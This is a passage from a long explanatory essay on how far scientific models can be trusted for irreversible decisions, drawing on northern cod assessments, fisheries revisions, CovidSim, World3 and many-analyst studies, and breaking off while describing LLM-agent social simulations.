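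The cod do seem to have increased, though. On the 2026 figures, the stock grew 60%, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. The 95% ranges for those two years (268,000–426,000 and 423,000–696,000) barely overlap. Natural mortality has fallen, and capelin were near their highest level since their collapse in 1991.

The size of the increase also depends on whether the model includes recent tagging data. Scientists tag cod and ask fishers to return the tags from any they catch. Heavier fishing should bring back more tags, but returns did not rise when catches did. In the model, few returns imply that boats are taking only a small share of the stock, so the stock must be large. The survey and catch data instead pointed to heavier fishing. This conflict made the estimates shift every time new data arrived, so in 2026 the scientists left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards.

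The department calls leaving out the tags an interim measure, and it doesn't know why returns stayed low. Fishers may have become less likely to report tags, the tagging may have missed northern areas where cod are increasing, or the surveys may have become better or worse at detecting fish. Leaving out the tags stabilised the estimates but didn't show which data were right. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) had put that year's stock at 524,000 tonnes. The 2026 assessment cut this to 449,000, so the change doesn't look like an attempt to justify a larger quota.

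The forecasts changed even more than the estimates. In 2025 the scientists calculated that catching about 42,600 tonnes a year would bring a 71% chance of decline within three years and a 27% chance of ending up in the Critical Zone. In 2026 they put these chances at 36% and 3% for almost the same catch. A minister who had treated the 2025 figures as settled would have been badly misled about their certainty.

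### Was it right to move the threshold?

Rice argues that cold, fresh water from the Arctic had made the region so much less productive that the old rebuilding target was out of reach, and that the department had been slow to admit it. Carey Bonnell of Ocean Choice International, a fishing company, also told Sustainable Fisheries UW that numbers will probably never return to mid-twentieth-century levels.

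These are good arguments for lowering a target, but the limit marks the point where serious harm begins, and a stock can be seriously harmed even if the ocean prevents it from recovering. The scientists also calculated the new limit from averages over the whole period since 1954, rather than tailoring it to present conditions, because Canadian policy favours the longest possible record.

The strongest technical objection came from Regular (2025), who leads the assessment. In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, he recommended setting the limit at the biomass that produces half the maximum number of young fish, which is 1/*b* in the curve above. He compared three versions of the model with different assumptions about natural mortality. The limit based on $B_{MSY}$ varied by about 260,000 tonnes across the versions, more than the limit now in force, while his preferred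 limit varied by 48,000 tonnes. In one version, using a different period for the averages changed $B_{MSY}$ itself by about a million tonnes.

The October 2023 reviewers chose the $B_{MSY}$ limit anyway, reasoning that it also accounts for how well fish survive and grow after they are born, and that it follows national guidance. Their choice is defensible, but the review's published summary doesn't give the stock's status under Regular's alternative, so its readers can't tell whether that limit would also have moved the cod out of the Critical Zone.

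Conservation groups did not reject the new model outright. In Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), the group's fisheries adviser, who attended the review, supported updating models as data improve. The group objected more strongly when fisheries managers set the Healthy Zone threshold in September 2025. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that the new threshold was 270,000 tonnes below the old danger line, and that industry can influence it because managers set it. Rebecca Schijns of Oceana Canada, another conservation group, called the 2025 quota increase a political choice that ignored the science.

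The fishing union FFAW-Unifor had campaigned for several years for a new model and a new limit (*Turning the Tide*, 2023). It later complained that the model was too pessimistic, objecting in *2J3KL Cod Assessment Highlights DFO's Failure to Predict Stock Status* (2025) that the department kept predicting declines while its estimates of the stock rose. On the 2026 figures, the union had a point. The 2024 and 2025 assessments both found that a decline in the following year was more likely than not at every catch level, but the stock grew both times.

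The growth since 2024 weakens Oceans North's argument that the cod were not recovering, but it doesn't resolve the group's complaint about the thresholds. There is reasonable evidence that the stock is not close to a point of no return. Regular found no sign that cod reproduced less successfully per spawner even at the lowest numbers on record, although he adds that the danger zone may lie at lower numbers than anyone has observed. The evidence that the stock is "healthy" is weaker, because whether it qualifies depends on the threshold chosen.

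Bonnell stresses that the government can change a quota every year, but a collapse is much harder to reverse, as the three decades after 1992 showed. Annual corrections protect the stock only if the next assessment detects a decline in time, which the assessments of the 1980s failed to do.

### Revisions in 230 fisheries

In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) examined how much assessments of 230 fish stocks changed in hindsight. They compared 756 estimates, each for the final year of an older assessment, with the latest assessment's estimate for the same stock and year. To make the stocks comparable, they divided each biomass by the highest biomass in that stock's history.

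On average, the older assessments overstated this fraction by 11.5%, but about one old estimate in 12 was more than double the later figure. For a typical stock, estimates for the same year changed by a factor of 1.4 between assessments. Edgar and colleagues note that such revisions often far exceed the modellers' published uncertainty ranges.

Overfished stocks had the worst errors, concentrated in the most recent year of each assessment, which matters most to managers. If a stock has stayed flat for a decade and its latest estimate is 30% too high, the graph will show a recovery. A few years later, a new assessment revises that point down, and the apparent recovery moves to the new final year. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries". When they corrected current assessments on the assumption that they contain errors like the past ones, 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed to below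 a tenth of their highest biomass, compared with 13 on the official figures. Nobody has observed the 11 additional collapses, which are extrapolated from past errors.

The method treats the latest assessment as the truth. Steven Cadrin, a fisheries scientist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, called the findings "invalid" partly because newer assessments may be just as wrong as older ones, according to a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2024). Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington added that many fishery managers already look back at past assessments to correct for such errors.

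Assessments of northern cod support Cadrin's objection. The 2024 estimate of 342,000 tonnes was 23% too low according to the 2025 assessment, but 1% too high according to the 2026 assessment.

Edgar and colleagues argue that the latest assessment should be the most accurate on average, because it uses the longest record and the most knowledge. Random revisions should also go up as often as down, whereas those for overfished stocks were consistently downward. But the researchers labelled a stock "overfished" when its latest estimate was low, and selecting stocks this way tends to make their earlier estimates look high. When they instead classified stocks by their condition five years before the final assessment year, the results changed little. That check helps, but the estimate of that earlier condition still comes from the latest assessment.

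In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) accept the findings and blame the errors mainly on standard models that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is. They would like simpler models, and they want managers to use the lower end of the uncertainty range when there is strong doubt about a model's results. For northern cod in 2026, the lower end is 1.4 times the limit, which is in the Cautious Zone.

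The 11.5% average can't be used to correct an individual model. Later assessments have mostly raised the official status of northern cod for a given year, contrary to the general pattern. The size of the revisions relative to the published uncertainty does apply to other cases.

### What happens when only the numbers vary

Published ranges are often too narrow because they cover uncertainty about a model's parameters but not about its structure. Researchers ran an unusually thorough test of the parameters in CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that influenced British lockdown policy in March 2020. The model simulates individual people in households, schools and workplaces, and has 940 input parameters. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers narrowed these to 60 and then to the 19 that mattered most. They ran the model 3,000 times for each of two lockdown scenarios, varying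 the 19 parameters without changing its equations.

To measure how much the model magnified doubt about its inputs, they divided the relative spread of the results by the average relative spread of the inputs:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{mean of }(\sigma/\mu)\text{ for the output}}{\text{mean of }(\sigma/\mu)\text{ for the inputs}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation and μ is the average. The ratio was about 3 in the stricter scenario and 2 in the other, so if the inputs typically varied by 10%, the predicted deaths varied by about 30% in the stricter scenario and 20% in the other. Three parameters caused half of the variation in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolated, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

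Imperial's original report predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few reached five or six times as many. A minister would have learned a lot from seeing this range in March 2020.

Even so, the range for the stricter scenario was clearly too low compared with the deaths Britain recorded. The range for the looser scenario came closer but still matched the data poorly. In both, the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the virus had begun spreading earlier than the modellers assumed. Changing the 19 parameters didn't correct this because the researchers had kept the starting conditions fixed. The mismatch shows that a range based on thousands of runs can miss what happens if all of them share a mistaken assumption. It doesn't prove that the equations were wrong, since the real lockdowns differed from the simulated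 ones and the Imperial team never claimed to predict the actual death toll.

### Why agreement between models is not a probability

One remedy is to compare several models with different structures, known as an ensemble. Edgar and colleagues recommend ensembles for fisheries, along with an independent "red team" that looks for pessimistic scenarios. In *The state of macro-energy systems research*, Moglen, Chawla and colleagues (2023) report the criticism that energy modellers concentrate on uncertain parameters and neglect structure. They say that comparing models has helped to show how much structural choices matter.

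When eight out of ten models show the stock above its limit, that amounts to an 80% chance only if the ten are something like a random sample of all the ways the sea might work. But they are the models that particular scientists happened to build, often with the same surveys, training and computer code.

Omissions that all the models share do the most damage. Suppose each of ten models has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten leave out the same cause, and there is a 10% chance that this cause matters, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Adding ten more models that leave it out would not bring the chance below 10%. For example, several teams modelled the 2001 livestock epidemic, but critics said that the models relied on inaccurate livestock numbers, a mistake that agreement between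 the teams could not have exposed.

The three versions of the cod model that Regular compared used different assumptions about natural mortality, but all of them depended on the same trawl surveys. In 2023 the survey began about four weeks early in the northernmost area and two weeks early in the next, so more cod than usual were probably still close to the shore, outside the area surveyed. If so, versions that don't correct for this would all underestimate the stock.

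Natural deaths are also hard to separate from unreported catches. The official model attributes most of the cod deaths of the early 1990s to natural causes. Its natural death rate peaks at 2.5, which means that only about 8% of adult fish would have survived a year even without fishing. Other scientists have argued that boats caught many of these fish without reporting them, and the department concedes that its model can't rule this out. Both explanations account for the missing fish, but natural deaths would be a reason to protect the capelin, while unreported catches would be a reason to police the boats.

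An ensemble is therefore more informative when its members disagree. The 260,000-tonne difference between Regular's three versions is solid evidence that the limit depends on doubtful assumptions, whereas agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the limit was right.

### Can a small structural error ruin a forecast?

The philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues argued in 2014 that, for many complex systems, a tiny error in a model's equations can ruin its forecasts, although modellers usually hope that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct forecasts. This is now known as the "hawkmoth effect", after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until it ruins a forecast.

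Two equations for an imaginary fish pond show how this can happen. Let *x* be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold:

$$x_{\text{next year}} = 4x(1-x)$$

$$x_{\text{next year}} = 3.98x(1-x) + 0.005$$

The second equation has slightly slower growth and adds a few fish that swim in from a stream. From the same starting number, the two predictions for the following year never differ by more than half a percentage point. If both start at 30% full, both give 99.4% after three years, but after ten years the first gives 4% and the second gives 99%.

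Suppose the second equation is true and a forecaster uses the first, running it from many starting points within a thousandth of a percentage point of 30%. Every run ends with the pond between 3% and 6% full in year ten. The forecaster would predict a near-certain crash, but the pond would actually be full. The runs allow for error in the starting number, but all of them use the wrong equation. Frigg and colleagues therefore think structural error is worse than sensitivity to starting conditions, because a spread of starting points can at least represent the effects of that sensitivity as a probability.

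The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) that examples like this one do not establish a general law. Frigg's side relies partly on the idea that many systems lack "structural stability", meaning that a small change in the equations can alter the system's overall pattern of behaviour. Winsberg and his co-authors answer that a system can lack structural stability without forecasts from models with slightly different equations diverging quickly. To establish a true counterpart of the butterfly effect, Frigg's side would need to show that small changes to equations have properties like those that define chaos, including rapid divergence.

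The reply is persuasive against the general claim. The pond is chaotic because its growth rate is extreme, and many real populations change far more slowly. A cod stock contains fish of many ages, so one odd year can't take it from near its maximum size to near zero and back. But the reply doesn't show that any particular model is safe, so modellers would still have to change the equations and see how long the forecasts stay close to the originals. Northern cod's status went from "critical" to "healthy" without any chaos, mainly because scientists had redefined the number they divided by.

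## Does fitting the past show that a model can predict a new action?

Modellers usually defend a model by showing that it matches past data. A good match is evidence that the model can predict what happens under similar conditions, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of an action that puts animals or people in conditions the data don't cover. The plan to cut the wild herd from 800 animals to 150 would do this if the agency has never counted fewer than 700.

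### Overfitting

Suppose the agency counts 710, 720, 760, 765 and 800 animals in five successive years. A straight line fitted to these counts rises by 22.5 animals a year and comes within 9 animals of every count. A curve with five adjustable numbers instead of two can pass through every count exactly. For the sixth year, the line predicts about 820 animals and the curve predicts 1,060, although the herd has never grown by more than 40 in a year.

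The curve is overfitted because it matches chance errors in the counts, such as animals hidden under trees when the survey plane flew over, and projects them into the future. Adding an adjustable number to a model never worsens its best fit to the old data, so a closer fit alone is not a reason to prefer the more complicated model.

The usual protection is an out-of-sample test, and here comparing the curve with the sixth count would show the error. This protection fails if the test data have influenced the model, as when test answers leak into an AI's training data. It is also weaker if an analyst tries hundreds of models on the same test and keeps the one that scores best, because that score may be due to luck. AI makes this easier to do by accident because it can write and score so many models.

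Even a clean out-of-sample test measures a model's accuracy only under the conditions in the test data. For example, a correct forecast for a herd of 820 is little evidence that the model can predict what will happen to a herd of 150.

### Two models that agree about the past

Here are two possible equations for the herd's yearly growth, where *N* is the number of animals:

$$\text{Model A:}\quad 0.3N\left(1-\frac{N}{1000}\right)$$

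$$\text{Model B:}\quad 0.1N\left(1-\frac{N}{1000}\right)\left(\frac{N}{200}-1\right)$$

In both models the herd stops growing at 1,000 animals, when it runs out of food. In model A, a small herd grows because each animal has plenty to eat. In model B, the last bracket turns negative below 200 animals, so a herd that small shrinks. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. It could happen if the animals had trouble finding mates or were too few to fend off wolves.

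| Herd size | Yearly growth in model A | Yearly growth in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 27 | 31.5 |
| 800 | 48 | 48 |
| 700 | 63 | 52.5 |
| 400 | 72 | 24 |
| 150 | 38 | −3 |

The models make nearly the same predictions at the herd sizes the agency has seen. But model A predicts that the herd will have recovered to about 770 animals ten years after the cut, while model B predicts that it will have fallen to about 112 and still be declining.

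The agency is unlikely to be able to tell from its records which model is right. Suppose an aerial count of 700 animals is typically off by 5%, or 35 animals. Growth is the difference between two counts, so the measured growth is typically off by about 50. An analyst who starts out thinking the models equally likely can update with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

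If the analyst measures growth of 60 in a herd of 700, the result is closer to model A's prediction but almost equally likely under both models. The first fraction on the right is therefore only about 1.01, and confidence in model A should rise from 50% to 50.2%. It would take about 90 separate pairs of counts at 700 animals to tell the models apart with reasonable confidence. No number of counts at 800 animals would distinguish them, because their predictions there are identical.

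Perfect counts wouldn't make the cut safe either. They could rule out model B, but a third model might match model A above 500 animals and still have an Allee effect below 200. Counts between 700 and 900 couldn't distinguish those two models. The agency needs evidence about small herds, such as old records from when this herd had 400 animals, or studies of how the species breeds in small groups elsewhere. The cod scientists had similar evidence because their records included years when the stock was very low.

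The hydrologist Keith Beven popularised the term "equifinality" for this problem, in which different models or parameter values fit the data about equally well. In 1992, he and Andrew Binley proposed a method called GLUE (generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation). The modeller runs the model with thousands of different parameter sets, discards those that fit the data badly, and weights the rest by how well they fit. The forecast is the spread of results from the remaining sets.

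Eker, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2018) observe in *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* that people have mostly used such methods to put an uncertainty range around an average result. For the herd, the average would be misleading. Averaging models A and B gives growth of about 18 animals in the first year after the cut, which neither model predicts and which makes the plan look fairly safe. The agency would do better to see both results, but it would see model B's only if somebody had thought to include that model.

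More data can correct a model only if the model's structure allows it. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Complex Socio-Ecological Networks* (Maldonado, Morales and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a 75-variable model of society and environment in Andalusia, Spain. The model was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect the probabilities of others. The researchers generated artificial data from it, so they knew the true structure, and then built new networks from samples of 500 to 100,000 cases. When a search procedure could draw any arrows, the new network's overall uncertainty approached the original's as the samples grew. Two simpler designs, which ruled out most arrows in advance, did not get closer even with 100,000 cases.

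The simpler designs did better at the narrower task of estimating the probabilities of a single variable in three scenarios. With enough data, all the designs approached the right level of uncertainty. With small samples, the simpler ones often gave more certain predictions than the true network. Maldonado and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the most probable answer stand out. But predictions with more certainty than the evidence warrants are dangerous when someone is about to shoot 650 animals.

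### Predicting the effect of an action

Predicting what will happen is a different task from predicting what will happen if somebody intervenes. Suppose rangers put out hay for the herd in hard winters but not in mild ones. In mild winters 30 animals die, and in hard winters, with hay, 80 die. A model trained on these records learns that hay goes with 50 extra deaths. It will keep passing out-of-sample tests as long as the rangers stick to their routine, because hay is a sign of a hard winter.

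Suppose the agency reads the model as advice and stops putting out hay. If 150 animals would die in a hard winter without hay, the new policy kills 70 more animals every hard winter. The agency couldn't have learned this from its records, because they contain no hard winter without hay.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference:

$$P(\text{deaths}\mid\text{hay})\neq P(\text{deaths}\mid do(\text{hay}))$$

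The left side describes deaths in years when an observer sees hay, and the right side describes deaths if somebody puts out hay regardless of the weather. To estimate the right side, the agency could withhold hay from a few valleys chosen at random. It could also compare equally severe winters with and without hay, if it had both, but it would first need to know that severity is what must be equal. That knowledge comes from understanding winters and animals, not from fitting the hay records more closely.

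A machine-learning model trained only on such records estimates the left side. An emulator may do better because modellers can change one input at a time in the runs used to train it, but it still copies the older model's mistakes.

The plan to cut the herd has the same problem. If the herd's past declines followed droughts, low numbers coincided with poor grazing, and the records can't separate their effects on breeding. Shooting animals in a wet year reduces the herd without harming the grass, so the survivors might breed much better than the herd did after past declines. They might also breed worse if hunters kill experienced females that would have survived a drought.

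### When people respond to the policy

People may also change their behaviour once they know about a policy, which makes its effects harder to predict. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this undermined the models governments were then using to choose economic policy. Their parameters described how people had behaved under the old policy, and nobody had reason to expect the same behaviour under a new one.

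A standard example concerns inflation. Suppose unemployment *u*, in percent, depends on how far inflation π exceeds the rate people expected:

$$u = 5-0.5(\pi-\pi_{\text{expected}})$$

In a hypothetical economy, inflation moves between 1% and 3% for years, and everybody expects 2%. An economist who doesn't account for expectations finds that the data fit *u* = 6 − 0.5π perfectly, where *u* is the unemployment rate and π is inflation, both in percent. The equation implies that the government can reduce unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%. At first this works. Then people start to expect 6% inflation, and firms and unions build it into prices and wages. Unemployment goes back to 5%, with inflation three times as high as before.

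Lucas wanted economists to model the things a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what they can produce, and to predict from these how people would respond. This is the right aim, but those things are also hard to measure, so a modeller can get them wrong. The economist Christopher Sims replied that most policy decisions are small variations within a pattern people already expect, so old relationships often hold well enough. His argument applies much less to an irreversible action, which is more likely to break the pattern.

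Socio-ecological models are open to the same criticism. *Using Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses in Socioecological Agent-Based Models* (Ligmann-Zielinska, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) simulates farmers in southwest Michigan who decide whether to take land out of production in return for government payments. Each farmer weighs money, retirement and other considerations, partly copies neighbours within half a kilometre, and offers land if the resulting willingness passes a threshold estimated from real data. If the government doubled the payments, or made the scheme permanent instead of ten years long, that threshold might no longer fit real farmers.

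The researchers also simplified their model by fixing the inputs that had little influence on how much land went fallow. The simpler version is easier to run and understand, and it gave a similar spread of results. But they measured influence under the existing scheme. An input that hardly matters now could matter a great deal under a new scheme, so simplifying a model this way might remove what a policymaker needs to know about.

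### One dataset and more than 170 teams

Even with the same data, the choice of model can depend on who does the analysis. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, measured how much difference this makes in ecology. They recruited 246 analysts in more than 170 teams and gave each team one of two unpublished datasets and a question to answer.

The first dataset covered 3,720 blue tit chicks from an experiment in an English wood, where researchers had moved chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. The teams used it to estimate how much competition with siblings affects a chick's growth. The second dataset recorded eucalyptus seedlings in 351 plots on Australian farmland, and the teams used it to estimate how grass cover affects the number of seedlings. They chose their own variables and methods, and other volunteers reviewed the methods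 without judging them by their results.

The teams' written conclusions were as follows. "Negative" means that more siblings went with less growth, or more grass with fewer seedlings.

| Conclusion | Blue tit teams | Eucalyptus teams |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 64 | 18 |
| No effect | 5 | 31 |
| Mixed | 5 | 8 |
| Positive | 0 | 6 |

The blue tit teams mostly agreed on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Of 131 usable results, 118 were negative. Converted to ordinary correlations, the results ranged from −0.91, close to a perfect negative relationship, to +0.36, with an average of −0.34. For the eucalypts, 15 of 79 results were significantly negative, 11 were significantly positive, and the rest were compatible with no effect.

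The teams also predicted the number of seedlings in a plot 15 metres square under three scenarios. In one scenario, the predictions ranged from 0.04 to 44 seedlings, even after the organisers had removed the most extreme answers. A land manager deciding whether to pay for planting would want to know which team's prediction to trust.

Results far from the average were no more likely to have received poor peer reviews. Keeping only teams with a self-described statistical expert didn't reduce the spread of results, and for the eucalypts the spread grew.

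The highest and lowest blue tit results came from the same analyst, who used the same explanatory variables to study the chicks' weight and the length of a leg bone. Two of those variables measured brood size, one just after the researchers moved the chicks and the other on day 14. The two measures were too similar for the analyst to separate their effects reliably. In one analysis the first measure appeared to help growth and the second to harm it, and in the other analysis the effects were reversed.

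Without the two highest and two lowest results, the teams' eucalyptus results differed about as much as one would expect from sampling error in a single study. Three of the extreme results used only 18, 90 and 117 of the 351 plots. The Conversation's *Two questions, hundreds of scientists, no easy answers* quotes Peter Vesk, who supplied the data, as saying that the average makes sense but the range is "gobsmacking".

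A similar dispute followed *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a social science study in which 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the results were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and +0.037 on a standardised scale. Nearly all the teams had therefore found an effect close to zero, and they disagreed mainly about whether it was statistically significant.

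Both objections are fair, and they are reasons to look at the size of an effect before its statistical significance. But they don't explain the spread in the blue tit results, which hardly shrank when the extremes were removed. A government that commissions one simulation gets the equivalent of one team's answer and can't see how other teams would have answered. Gould and colleagues discuss multiverse analysis, in which an analyst repeats the work with many combinations of reasonable choices. This is only a partial remedy, because someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable.

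### What would it mean to validate a model?

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. A proof in arithmetic is a closed system because it contains everything relevant to it, but natural systems such as aquifers and fisheries are open. Scientists know their properties only in part, and a factor they left out of the model may affect the system later.

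Matching past data doesn't prove that a model is right. If the herd grows by 48, as model A predicts, model A could still be wrong, because model B predicts the same growth. Two errors in a model can also cancel each other out for years and then stop doing so. And when a prediction fails, you can't tell from the failure alone whether the equations, the parameters or the measurements were wrong. Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that repeated successes can raise confidence in a model, but they thought models were most useful for exploring questions and challenging assumptions.

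The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, given who will use it and how, rather than whether it is true. Models A and B can't both be true, but both are adequate for predicting the size of next year's herd if it stays between 700 and 900 animals. The agency can establish this by checking a few years of forecasts.

Parker's view is more useful to a decision maker because it focuses on the decision, but it doesn't make evidence for a new action easier to get. People can judge a model by its record if they have used it many times for the same purpose. An untried action has no such record, so the case for adequacy has to rest on reasons to think that the model includes the right causes and that they will keep working the same way. The agency must show that model A is close to the truth about small herds, the kind of claim Oreskes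 and her co-authors considered very hard to establish.

"Useful" can also mean too many things. Eker and colleagues list uses for models that range from condensing data to helping citizens see which values are influencing a debate. A model can work very well in a workshop even if its forecasts are worthless.

Their survey shows that modellers haven't settled the question. The researchers reached modellers and policy analysts through their own professional networks and received 164 usable responses.

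| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Usefulness is the most important criterion of validity | 79% |
| Accurate representation of reality is the most important criterion | 67% |
| Reproducing past data is strong evidence of accurate projections | 41% (33% disagree) |
| Decision makers find a model credible if it replicates past data | 62% |

Most respondents agreed with both of the first two statements, although only one criterion can be the most important. People who build models favored usefulness more than people who only use them did. Roughly a third agreed with the equifinality argument that replicating the past can't establish validity because several models can do it, and another third disagreed.

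The fourth answer may reflect scientists' views more than officials', since most respondents were scientists guessing what officials want. If they guessed right, modellers have an incentive to focus on matching the past because it convinces their clients, even though fewer than half of the modellers think it is strong evidence about the future.

The survey also asked about models used to explore several possible futures. For these models, 79% of respondents rejected the idea that a model should be judged more by its output than by its structure. But Eker and colleagues report that the most common test of such models is still to compare one baseline scenario with historical data.

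### World3 and the predicted collapse

World3 is the best-known model whose reputation rests on matching the past. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller commissioned by the Club of Rome, an international think tank. World3 divides the world into population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. More people have more children, and some of what factories produce is used to build more factories, so both grow exponentially until something stops them.

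In the standard run scenario, resources become scarcer and extracting them takes a growing share of industrial capital. That leaves less for farms, services and new factories, so production falls, and later the population does too. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020), welfare in this scenario stops rising around 2020 and the collapse starts around 2030. The book had 12 scenarios, and the team insisted that none was a prediction.

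Other people have treated the standard run as a forecast. The Australian researcher Graham Turner compared it with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that it matched the data better than two scenarios that were more hopeful. The University of Melbourne's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, a summary of the 2014 paper, calls the book's forecasts accurate and tells readers to expect the early stages of collapse "soon". Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, noted that Turner had given a date, 2015. No global collapse happened that year.

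*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) repeated the exercise with newer data and four scenarios from a later version of World3. The table shows how far each scenario was from the latest data on three of the ten variables, and how often it was the closest match, including ties.

| Scenario | Later this century | Population | Food per person | Welfare | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
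| Standard run | Collapse from lack of resources | −6% | −15% | −4% | 4 |
| Double the resources | Collapse from pollution | −5% | −14% | −2% | 6 |
| Exceptional technology | Decline without collapse | −5% | −12% | −1% | 7 |
| Stabilised world | No collapse | −11% | −10% | −1% | 3 |

These four scenarios end very differently, but on most of the variables they had barely separated by 2020, which is equifinality on a global scale. The clearest example is the stabilised world, which assumes that from 2002 people chose small families and deliberately limited industrial output. That didn't happen, yet this scenario matched the data most closely on food and tied for the closest match on welfare. It did worse on population and had the fewest closest matches overall.

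Herrington acknowledges that the counts are fragile. For welfare, the exceptional-technology scenario was counted as the best fit only because its 40% error in the rate of change was within the 50% limit, while two other scenarios had errors of 62% and 67%. One more year of data could change that result.

World3 deserves some credit because its makers last fitted this version to data around 1990, and most of its values were within 20% of the data for the next three decades. But population, the variable it predicted best, was easy to predict. According to the United Nations, the world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Extending a straight line through those two figures gives about 7.7 billion for 2020, when the true figure was 7.8 billion. This projection is more accurate than all four World3 scenarios, although it includes no limits to growth.

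World3's forecast of collapse depends on non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, which are the hardest parts of the model to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) observe that researchers can compare the growth parts with public data, but can't easily do so for these two. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the herd. If a model that ends in collapse and a model that doesn't both predict growth until 2020, then growth until 2020 is almost no evidence about which is right.

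In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the match by having a program adjust 35 parameters until World3 came as close as possible to eight series of data from the past 50 years. The total error fell by 18% compared with the standard run, but the match got worse for food, resources and welfare, and the error for welfare doubled. The researchers used all the data for fitting, so they had none left for an out-of-sample test.

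Some of the new parameters are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect went from 20 years to 116, which moved the peak of pollution about 50 years into the future. Such values suggest that the program was adjusting some parameters to compensate for faults elsewhere in the model. When the team changed the starting values and the weights for the eight series, it got different parameters but similar total errors.

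In the refitted model, resource depletion still causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues found the same pattern in all their variations and regard it as more trustworthy than any date. That is a reasonable defence against complaints about particular parameters, but it isn't evidence that the model's structure is right, because every variation kept the same equations. Critics of World3 have always objected mainly to those equations. The economist Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity would raise prices and push people towards substitutes, and the model doesn't include this response. Herrington answers that even the scenarios with very rapid technological progress end in decline, but that result also comes from World3's equations.

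The studies don't agree on which scenario the world is following. Turner chose the standard run, Herrington counted more close matches for exceptional technology and doubled resources, and Nebel and colleagues ranked the standard run slightly ahead of doubled resources. Together they resemble a small many-analysts study, since they used different versions of World3, different data and different measures of error. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) adds that the long argument over accuracy has drawn attention away from the value judgements built into the scenarios.

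Ugo Bardi, a chemist who has written a book defending *The Limits to Growth*, draws a much bolder conclusion from the refitting. He wrote on PelicanWeb in November 2025 that people are getting close to forecasting a collapse the way they forecast the path of a tropical storm. The comparison doesn't work because meteorologists have checked their forecasts against many storms, while nobody has checked World3 against a global collapse. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's connections hold only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. This is close to Lucas's objection, and it applies to the collapse itself, the most important part of the forecast.

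If the standard run is right about the cause of the collapse, resource extraction should already be taking a growing share of the world's industrial capital, at the expense of farming and services. Researchers could measure that share now, and a steady rise would be stronger evidence than another decade of population data matching the model's curve. Herrington made a start by tracking the share of the world's output that goes to health and education, but scored the figures only on how closely they followed the model.

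## How well do AI agents predict what people will do?

Language models can often predict which of several messages will change Americans' survey answers the most. They are much worse at predicting what a particular person will answer. There is very little evidence that a simulated society can predict how a real one will respond to a new policy, which is what an official considering an irreversible policy usually needs to know.

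### How a simulated society works

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 991 simulations in which 100 agents discuss political topics on an imitation social network. The environment is deliberately conventional, so it is a good guide to how such simulations work.

The researcher first gives each agent a persona, with a name, an age, an occupation and a score on each of five personality traits, which the software draws at random from a distribution the researcher has chosen. Each agent also has an opinion on each topic, from −3 to +3. Other teams start from real people. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds each persona from a user's posts on X or the Chinese network Weibo, then trains the model on what users did. The choice of personas affects the forecast. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, found that personas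 written by a language model can push forecasts of US presidential elections well away from the real results.

Each agent also needs a memory, because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software supplies it again. The software stores a record of what each agent has seen and adds some of it to later prompts. In PolicySim, the chance that a stored memory comes back depends on its age and on how closely it matches the post the agent is reading:

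$$P(\text{recall})\propto e^{-\lambda\times\text{age}}\times\text{similarity}$$

A larger λ makes the agents forget faster, and the researchers have to choose its value.

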